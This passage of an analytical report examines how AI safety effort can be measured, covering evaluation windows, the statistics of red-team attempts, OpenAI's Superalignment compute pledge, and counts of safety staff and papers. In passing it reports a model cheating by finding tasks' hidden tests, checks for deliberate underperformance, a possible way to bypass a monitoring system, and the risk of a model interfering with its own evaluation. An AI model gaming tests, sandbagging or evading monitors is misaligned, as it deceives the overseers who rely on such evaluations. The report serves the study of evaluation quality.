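The useful time in a testing window can also be much shorter than the window itself. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as the final version on 11 November. The next day, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected this version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on 14 November, two days after the warning. METR collected almost all of its published results after the warning, so the first eight days of the two-week evaluation contributed little to them.

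The number of days is also a poor guide to how much evidence evaluators examined. During the three weeks with GPT-5, METR used an automated monitor to check 789 runs for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. During the two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, about a tenth as many, and called the sample very limited.

Some limits would remain even if evaluators had months to test. METR noted that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would have been before it received access. It was testing for risks from a company's internal use of a model or from theft, both of which can happen before release. METR therefore wanted evaluators to test during or before training, or to judge whether the next model would also be safe. It also said that background information from OpenAI had made it much more confident in its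 conclusions than in earlier evaluations, an improvement that can't be measured by counting days of testing.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by finding a task's hidden tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. Running the same tasks for another week would have reduced the statistical error, but it wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

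Developers' own staff also work under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software for testing that same model and to analyse the results. The company saw no significant danger in this case, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation and that hurried teams might accept code they did not fully understand.

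Time can also directly affect a test's result. Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, with help from one of its models, and counted the critical failures in their plans.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

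Participants using Opus 4.6 appeared to get less help than those using the older Opus 4.5, but they also had a day less. Anthropic said that the different conditions might explain some of the gap. Each of the three groups used a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the time. A reader who didn't know the time limits could easily conclude that the newer model was less dangerous.

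### The 2025 report of shortened testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing, from months to days according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) said that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, and that the testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, which one current tester called reckless.

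When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models. A policy can explain how a company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but it doesn't show how long testers had with any particular model.

The published access windows support the report for the months before it appeared. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 the following February. It then had about three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released later in April, and three weeks with GPT-5, so the published windows do not show that short access became permanent.

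The contrast with GPT-4 may also arise partly because the figures measure different things. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch, and worked with them while the model was still changing. The shorter figures are the time particular evaluators had with a nearly finished model. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both models, either the length of the whole testing campaign or the time individual evaluators had.

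Testers can even do more work in a shorter period. FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks on ChatGPT agent, but 80 hours over one week on GPT-5. For GPT-5 it found several partial vulnerabilities and a possible way to bypass the monitoring system, though the bypass substantially degraded the model's answers. A shorter period does more harm when testers have to wait for a laboratory result, learn an unfamiliar system or design a new experiment, because adding people cannot speed up all of these.

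### How many attempts are enough

Readers can use the number of attempts to calculate how much a test can reveal, provided that the attempts are independent. If a model fails on a share *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 3,000 attempts without a failure, the bound is 0.1 per cent, which would still mean about 1,000 failures across a million similar conversations.

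OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent show how results from a small number of attempts can mislead. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI reported that the model had failed all 16 attempts at a simulated attack called Simple Privilege Escalation. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 30 attempts, and it succeeded once. OpenAI attributed the higher score to the larger number of attempts. If the true success rate was one in 30, there was a 58 per cent chance of seeing no successes in 16 attempts. The earlier result was compatible with any success rate up to about 17 per cent.

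Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how many attempts a developer needs to support different claims. The second column below gives the number of attempts at which a model with the stated failure rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of having no failures. The third column gives the number of attempts without a failure that would shift the odds tenfold towards a model that fails half as often.

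| Failure rate | Attempts to make a false pass unlikely | Attempts to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used sets of test questions, the largest of which had 2,100. Seven of the eight had at least the 299 questions needed for a failure rate of 1 in 100, but none had enough for 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 59 per cent chance of completing AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure. Kaur concludes that the size of a test is useful evidence about common failures but much weaker evidence about rare, catastrophic ones. The failure rates are assumptions, because few developers have published good estimates, but whatever the true rate is, a failure that is ten times rarer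 requires about ten times as many attempts.

### Testers who repeat themselves

The calculation above treats each attempt as new evidence, but testers return to the same ideas, so their attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same group, from 0 for none to 1 for complete repetition.

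If 100 testers make 30 attempts each, they make 3,000 in total. With a correlation of 0.1 between one tester's attempts, the effective number is 3,000/(1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 769. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Kaur cautions that using the effective number this way is an approximation and, when the correlation is large, recommends a model that represents it directly.

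The correction also shows that adding people can be more useful than adding hours. With the same correlation, 300 testers making 10 attempts each would also make 3,000 attempts, but the effective number would be 1,579, about twice as high. If the original 100 testers made 300 attempts each, the total would rise tenfold to 30,000, but the effective number would reach only 971 and could never exceed 1,000 however many attempts they made. The number of testers and the number of attempts per tester are therefore more informative together than either is alone, as long as the testers work independently.

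Automated tests have the same problem. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 queries, but they came from only about 750 starting instructions. If the audit had found no failures and the queries had been independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.003 per cent. If queries from the same instruction had a correlation of 0.1, the bound would be about 0.04 per cent, or 14 times as high. Anthropic warned that the audit was certain to miss some very rare failures because it was so much smaller than real use.

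Developers seldom publish enough detail for readers to make this correction. Kaur reviewed nine documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. It sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. Readers could therefore estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what a user experiences.

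### Attackers who adapt

Even a very large number of independent attempts gives a bound only for attempts like those in the test. For example, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is useful evidence about similar coding work, but much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because attackers look for requests that work and then repeat them.

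On a platform run by the company Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts to get information on biological weapons from GPT-5 and submitted 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks, about one for every hundred attempts. An attacker who learned of a successful method could start with it and might succeed almost every time. Kaur states mathematically that the failure rate can be close to zero in the test and close to 100 per cent in use if all the failures come from kinds of input that the test almost never samples but users enter constantly.

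Skilled red teamers search for such regions by adapting each attempt to the last response. This makes them more likely to find a fault, but it also means their attempts are not independent. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, whether it contains ten attempts or a thousand. A second trial would need a new tester, or at least a fresh start, with no information from the first.

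OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks in GPT-5 over 10 days. They worked for about 380 hours in total, or 20 hours each, and used a shared Slack channel to build on one another's discoveries. Sharing ideas was a sensible way to find faults, but it made their attempts less independent. If the group had found nothing, its result would have counted as closer to one trial than to 19.

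The group submitted 46 reports, or one for every eight hours of work. OpenAI judged that only three, or one for every 127 hours, contained information of practical use for developing biological weapons, and said that another safeguard would have blocked all three. Reporting hours and findings together is more informative than reporting either alone, but a low rate of discovery could still mean either that the model was hard to break or that the testers were looking in the wrong places.

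Kaur proposes measuring how well a campaign distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose a type of campaign finds a serious fault in 90 per cent of unsafe models and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 attempts without a failure to provide as much evidence. But if a campaign reports a fault in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, finding nothing reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Five such campaigns would together provide less evidence than one of the first kind.

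These percentages are only illustrative. To measure the first one, a developer would have to run the campaign on models it knows are unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers catch them. If they published that rate, 380 hours of testing could be strong evidence, because readers would know how often similar campaigns find a real fault. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure because it requires models that the developer can be confident are acceptable.

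This method is also less reliable if the model recognises tests. The model may behave well for the red team even though the deliberately unsafe reference model did not, so the campaign would seem better at finding faults than it is. More attempts would not help if the model followed the same strategy in all of them. This is why Apollo wanted new experiments for Opus 4.6, not just more runs of its existing tests.

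### Hours and quality in financial auditing

Financial auditing has a much longer record of published effort figures. Since 2001, listed companies in the United States have had to disclose what they pay their auditors. South Korean companies also publish how many hours their auditors work, which is a closer equivalent of testing time.

*Audit Effort and Earnings Management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) found a link between hours and quality in 9,738 Greek audits from 1994 to 2002. Companies whose auditors had worked fewer hours were more likely to have made accounting adjustments that increased their reported profits, and more likely to have used such adjustments to turn a small loss into a small profit.

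Spending more hours on an audit does not always make it better. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees*, studied a South Korean rule, in force from 2006 to 2010, that made companies change audit firms periodically. Audit hours and fees rose after the rule took effect, but the quality of audits by the newly appointed firms did not change significantly. A new auditor may need many of the extra hours to learn how the client's business works, much as an outside evaluator has to learn a developer's systems.

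Both studies had to infer audit quality from unusual accounting adjustments because nobody can observe it directly. They also had to allow for auditors spending longer on large or risky clients, which can make long audits look worse than short ones. AI developers may also test their most dangerous models more, so testing could appear to make models less safe in a simple comparison.

The comparison with AI is limited because auditors follow common standards and examine thousands of companies every year, while frontier developers release far fewer models and their evaluators use different tests and have different access. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how a model's safety testing turned out to compare with the hours. The Greek results make it reasonable to ask questions when a developer's testing time is unusually low for the type of model and test. They do not provide a minimum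 number of hours for AI, or a reason to believe that a developer reporting 9,000 hours tested its model better than one reporting 5,000.

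## Whether shares of computing power and money can be checked

Testing hours and access windows describe work on particular models, while a share of a company's compute or money could cover all of its safety work, including research unrelated to the next release. Campaigners often demand such a share, for example a third of research budgets. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023.

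### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team would work out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intentions. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Leike wrote on Twitter that 20 per cent was "not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

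The words "to date" limited the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute grew quickly, 20 per cent of that amount would be far less than 20 per cent of what it used over the four years. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had yet to buy.

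OpenAI was vaguer about who would get the compute. It promised the 20 per cent to solving the problem, not to the Superalignment team. It also expected "many teams to contribute", including by scaling up new methods for use in products, so compute used by other teams could count towards the 20 per cent. But OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing safety work on models such as ChatGPT, which suggests that routine testing of those models would not count.

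### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after forming it. Both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other teams. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

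According to these sources, the Superalignment team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

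Leike publicly supported part of this account, writing after he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", though he gave no number. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their stock in the company. All of them said the allocation was far below 20 per cent, but they disagreed about when the problems became serious. Five said that access got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had struggled from the start.

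OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had replied to Leike on social media that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as new models raised the stakes. They described an approach that put more emphasis on testing models under development. In the parts of the reply that Kahn reports, they neither denied the shortage nor gave a figure for the team's compute.

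Summaries of a New Yorker article from April 2026 put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent. Whether this broke OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge depends on what OpenAI had promised and which total the figure is a share of.

### Four readings of the promise

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never set a clear method for calculating the 20 per cent. The team didn't know whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

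An invented example shows how much the reading of the pledge matters. Suppose a developer has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge. Its yearly compute starts at 100 units and triples each year, to 300, 900 and 2,700, for a four-year total of 4,000. The table gives the units that go to safety under four readings, with their share of the compute for that period in brackets.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
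|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

Safety gets 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The most generous reading is probably what many people understood by "20 per cent", but it conflicts with the words "to date". The other three readings fit the wording. They differ partly because "compute" can mean either an amount of processing or the chips that do it. A fixed amount of processing is eventually used up, whereas a fifth of the company's chips would produce 20 units a year until they wore out.

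In the second year of this example, a team that received 1.7 per cent of the company's compute would have received all it was due under the first reading, and about a quarter of what it was due under the third. OpenAI could therefore have kept the narrowest version of its promise if the reported 1 to 2 per cent is a share of the company's growing total. If it is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, the team received less than an equal yearly instalment.

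Kahn's report has a similar gap. On an even four-year schedule, the team would have been due only about 4 per cent of the July 2023 compute by the time OpenAI disbanded it. The sources said it never got close to 20 per cent, but that doesn't show whether it got 4. The lack of any agreed method is stronger evidence against OpenAI, because a team can't plan its research around a promise if nobody will tell it how much compute to expect.

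OpenAI had an innocent reason to leave most of the compute until late, because it planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then run it with "vast amounts of compute". A small budget in the early years would fit that plan, but it would also make the pledge impossible to judge before the four years end in July 2027. In the example, a developer that had used no compute for safety for three years could still deliver all 20 units in the fourth, using 0.7 per cent of that year's compute.

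Even with one agreed reading, outsiders couldn't have checked the pledge. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much compute it had secured, so nobody outside the company could work out what 20 per cent of it was. OpenAI also didn't promise to report how much compute it used.

### What company accounts contain

Financial accounts are a more regular source of information about spending than anonymous employees. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, has broken down the expenses of three developers. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. For the third, Anthropic, Epoch relied on reports in The Information of the company's projections for 2025, and it calls the resulting estimates somewhat speculative.

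| Expense | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | $4,100 million (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2,700 million (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2,900 million (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
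| Other | Included under staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |

Epoch's breakdown has no separate line for safety work, which would fall under all four headings. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests uses research compute, while monitoring live conversations uses the compute that serves customers. Safety researchers' salaries are a staff cost, and fees for outside red teamers would probably come under "other".

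These totals set an upper limit on safety spending. If MiniMax had announced that it spent $60 million on safety researchers' pay in those nine months, readers could have rejected the claim, because the company spent only $48 million on all its staff. But the accounts are consistent with any amount from zero to $48 million. A third of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 would have cost about $1.4 billion, and readers can't tell from Epoch's figures whether the company spent that much on safety or a tenth of it.

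### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic recently published far more about its finances because it sold stock to the public in November 2026. Before doing this, a US company must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October, and the company had amended it three times by 17 November. On the cover, Anthropic describes a commitment to AI safety and a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose, without giving an amount of money or computing power for either.

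*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) focuses on safety and regulation in the October version. The passages it quotes are mostly warnings to investors about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, the damage a safety incident could do to the business, and the chance that regulation Anthropic supports will slow its growth. None of the quoted passages includes a safety headcount, a safety budget or a share of compute.

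*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also examines the October version closely. Its ten main takeaways include roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, but no amount for safety. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Neither article rules out a safety figure elsewhere in the filing, though both writers would probably have been interested in one.

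In one of the warnings that Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that regulators had used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny and could impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". A company that was alone in publishing its safety share would have the same worry, especially if the share was small, which helps explain why a developer might leave the figure out.

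A safety figure in a prospectus would be more credible than one in a blog post, because investors can sue over materially false statements. But it wouldn't be officially checked, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy or adequacy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the figures for the latest quarter were also unaudited.

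### Secured compute and its price

Anthropic's filings also show that a phrase like "the compute we've secured" can be unclear even when a company publishes a lot of financial information. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure from the October version. A week later, Anthropic gave a total of about $895.4 billion for leases and purchase commitments, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. The company will spend this over the next two decades, according to Rijo.

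If Anthropic had promised safety 20 per cent of the compute it had secured, the promise could have been worth about $83 billion on the first figure or $179 billion on the second. It would have been worth much less if "secured" meant only chips already running. The total also changes quickly. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two versions of the filing.

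Differences in price also make the comparison harder. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, or about 29 per cent of its operating costs, on compute it had rented at short notice. The company said this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Two developers could therefore use the same number of chip-hours for safety and report very different spending.

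The same problem can arise inside one company. Suppose a developer uses 90 units of compute at $1 each under long contracts and rents another 10 at $2 each, for a total of $110. Its safety researchers use 10 units, which is 10 per cent of the compute. Their share of the spending is 9 per cent if the accountants assign them the $1 units and 18 per cent if the accountants assign them the $2 units. The researchers do the same work either way, so a pledge in money would need a rule for pricing compute as well as a definition of safety.

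### Effort figures for capability work

Developers publish some figures on the money and time they spend on work that shows what their models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days.

To calculate this median, OpenAI needed records of how much AI each researcher used. With a list of its safety researchers, it could presumably calculate the same figure for them, or their share of the total. It would still have to decide who belonged on the list, but that is easier than deciding the purpose of every task.

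The $2,400 figure is a limited guide to total spending. It is based on the list prices a customer would pay, not what it costs OpenAI to run the models. It is also a median, so it doesn't show how much the heaviest users use. If nine researchers each use $2,400 of AI a day and a tenth uses $100,000, the median is $2,400 but the average is $12,160. A few safety researchers running large experiments could account for most of their team's compute without affecting its median.

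In July 2026, Anthropic published the cost of a single project in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The cost of a project like this is easy to calculate because the project has a beginning, an end and a single purpose.

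Much safety testing, such as an automated search for jailbreaks or a behavioural audit, also consists of separate jobs on identifiable chips, so a developer could record what each job costs. OpenAI's 200,000 GPU-hours for GPT-6 Astra is already a figure of this kind. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that testing cost $300,000, about three times as much as the HAWK attack and the same as 125 days of AI use by OpenAI's median researcher. These comparisons are rough because the GPU-hours cover only part of the testing and the prices are of different kinds.

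Developers have different incentives when they report the cost of a capability and the cost of safety testing. A low cost makes a capability more impressive, since many more people can afford an attack that costs $100,000 than one that costs $100 million. But a low cost for safety testing can look like neglect, even if the testing is efficient. The capability figures may also be selective. The $100,000 is the cost of an attack that worked, and a fair estimate of the cost of such discoveries would include any failed attempts.

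The difference in what developers publish is therefore weak evidence that safety costs are harder to measure. For individual projects, they appear to be about as easy to measure. A share of the whole company's compute is harder to report because the developer must also calculate, if not reveal, the total, and rivals could learn from changes in it. But OpenAI already had some of the necessary records in 2023 and 2024. If it set a compute budget for the Superalignment team every quarter, as Kahn's sources said, it could have compared that budget with its total without any new measurements.

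A team's budget is still an imperfect measure of safety effort. The team may not use its whole allocation, and other teams may do safety work with their own. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool, so it has less reason than most developers to set a fixed figure. A share measured over one day or week could be unusual, so an average over a quarter or a year would be more useful.

### Shared training runs

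Compute that makes a model both safer and more useful is the hardest to classify. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute on a new model. Pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of text, takes 900. Later training on examples of good answers takes 80, and a quarter of those examples teach the model to behave safely. Safety tests take the last 20. The developer could calculate the safety share in at least four ways.

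| What counts as safety | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tests only | 20 | 2% |
| The tests and a quarter of the later training | 40 | 4% |
| The tests and all the later training | 100 | 10% |
| The tests, a quarter of the later training, and a proportional part of pretraining | 400 | 40% |

The last method divides pretraining between safety and other work, much as a company might divide a building's rent between departments. Safety accounts for 40 of the 100 units that the developer can assign more directly, so it also gets 40 per cent of the 900 units of pretraining. The developer would then exceed a target of one third, although the target had no effect on how it trained or tested the model.

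Part of the cost of pretraining is arguably also a cost of safety research, because researchers can't study how an advanced model deceives people until somebody has trained one. But if the aim is to find out what a company gives up for safety, the extra cost of safety work is a better measure, because it leaves out everything the company would have spent anyway. That normally includes pretraining, since the developer would have trained the model in order to sell it.

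The extra compute is easier to calculate for tests than for training, because the developer could have skipped the tests and saved 20 units. The safety examples make up a quarter of the later training, but removing them might save more or less than a quarter of that stage's compute if the model then needed different examples to become useful. The developer could find out by repeating the stage without them, but this might take another 60 units, three times as much as the tests used.

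Auditors with access to the company's records could confirm that the tests used 20 units and the later training 80. They could also check whether the developer used the same method as the year before. But they couldn't find the correct share of the 900 units in those records, because that depends on what one chooses to count.

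## Whether outsiders can estimate safety staffing and research

Journalists, researchers and bloggers without access to AI companies' internal staff records have estimated safety staffing and research by counting employees, publications and job advertisements, tracking departures, and asking the companies directly. Their figures for the same company can differ more than tenfold, largely because they differ on whom to count as safety staff.

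### Counting staff

The best-known estimate comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called it rough in March 2026. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

Producing a figure like this requires deciding which jobs count as safety, finding the people who hold them, and choosing a total to divide by. Mentat reports that Olson did not disclose her counting method or define "safety role". The term could cover alignment researchers, red teamers, policy staff, and trust and safety staff (who deal with fraud and other abuse of a product).

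The 11,000 employees also include salespeople, lawyers and accountants. Assuming half of the 11,000 are technical staff, the same 373 people make up 6.8 per cent of technical staff. The table shows how the percentage changes if the count of 373 is also wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

| Safety staff | Share of 11,000 employees | Share of an assumed 5,500 technical staff |
|---|---|---|
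| 187 | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 373 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 746 | 6.8% | 13.6% |

The highest share is eight times the lowest. All six are small compared with the third of research budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for, but they are shares of staff rather than budget, and a small team can use a lot of compute.

The average also doesn't show how much companies differ. Mentat cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes those numbers, about 170 people are left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on the column, puts OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 and Anthropic's at about 1,500. OpenAI's safety share would be 4.4 per cent. Anthropic would need 67 of the remaining 170 people to match it, and would reach 11 per cent if it employed all of them.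 The published numbers therefore don't show whether Anthropic, which has built its brand on safety, has a larger share of its staff working on it than OpenAI does.

In March, OpenAI was planning to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If it still had 200 safety staff then, their share of the workforce would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 per cent. It would need about 356 safety staff to keep the share constant.

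A broader estimate, from September 2025, was meant to cover everyone working on AI safety. Its author used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and judged how many full-time equivalents each had. The result was about 600 people in technical safety research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy. The author estimated that 40 people worked on technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance staff each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

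A reader was surprised by how small the staff numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were and asked where they came from. The author had based them partly on the companies' research agendas and published work, and had tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of how models work internally). The author accepted that the numbers might be too low, because the companies had grown quickly and many other employees might sometimes work on safety.

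Estimates of staff based on published work also miss teams that publish nothing. A company that keeps its safety research secret will appear to employ fewer safety researchers than an equally large competitor that publishes. These estimates also can't be used as an independent check on a count of publications, because both depend on what the company chose to release.

Even an exact headcount would reveal less about effort than it did a few years ago. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, an index of its data and analysis, includes an October 2026 finding that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. A safety team whose size hasn't changed may now do much more work if it uses agents as heavily as its colleagues do, or may be falling behind if it has less access to them.

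### Counting publications

The January 2026 analysis *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looked at research output instead of staff. Its author, a blogger, collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. The blogger used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The blogger then converted each safety probability into a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results to show how its safety share had changed over time.

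The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, a decline the blogger called "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. The blogger concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from the period around 2023, and that people judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. The blogger also offered another explanation for the decline, that Anthropic's safety research had kept its share of the work while the product side had started to publish more.

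The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so classifying one post differently can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. Titles also don't always show that a paper is about safety. Anthropic has published safety research under the titles "Activation Oracles" and "Subliminal Learning", and a model would be unlikely to label either as safety unless its training data covered this work.

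The sample included neither of those posts, because the analysis missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research. After a reader pointed this out, the blogger said that a second version would need to include Anthropic's blog. The reader's list of missing items, which Claude had generated, had 15 entries and was incomplete.

In an invented example, Anthropic's main blog has 30 posts in the latest year and 10 are about safety, a share of 33 per cent. Adding 15 safety posts from the other blog would raise the share to 25 out of 45, or 56 per cent. Most of the missing items appear to be recent, so adding them would raise the safety share more in later years than in earlier ones and might remove the decline.

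A more basic objection is that companies publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company completes 100 projects in a year, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes eight of the safety projects and 12 of the capabilities projects, safety makes up 40 per cent of its publications but 10 per cent of its research. If it does the same mix of research the next year and again publishes eight safety projects, but only four on capabilities, the published share rises to 67 per cent. OpenAI's rising share could therefore reflect more safety research, less openness about everything else, or both.

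The blogger had expected frontier companies to publish successful capability research eventually, perhaps after six months. The critic replied that the companies rarely share such work at all, and that only private data could show how much of their effort on language models goes to safety. If the critic is right, collecting more papers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct its bias.

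Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models and is free to publish it, which instead lowers safety's share of its papers. The blogger still thought this share reflected how researchers spend their time better than the other two companies' shares did, because theirs came from selected posts on a company website. The three shares therefore reflect three different publication policies.

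The blogger suggested counting preprints, which researchers post before formal publication. This would avoid some of the differences between company websites. The blogger also proposed weighting each item by its number of authors. A paper by 30 people would then count for more than one by two, though some of the 30 might have contributed only a few days. Broader counts don't help much with individual companies either. For example, the estimate cited by Bengio and colleagues, that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, covers the whole field.

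### Counting job advertisements

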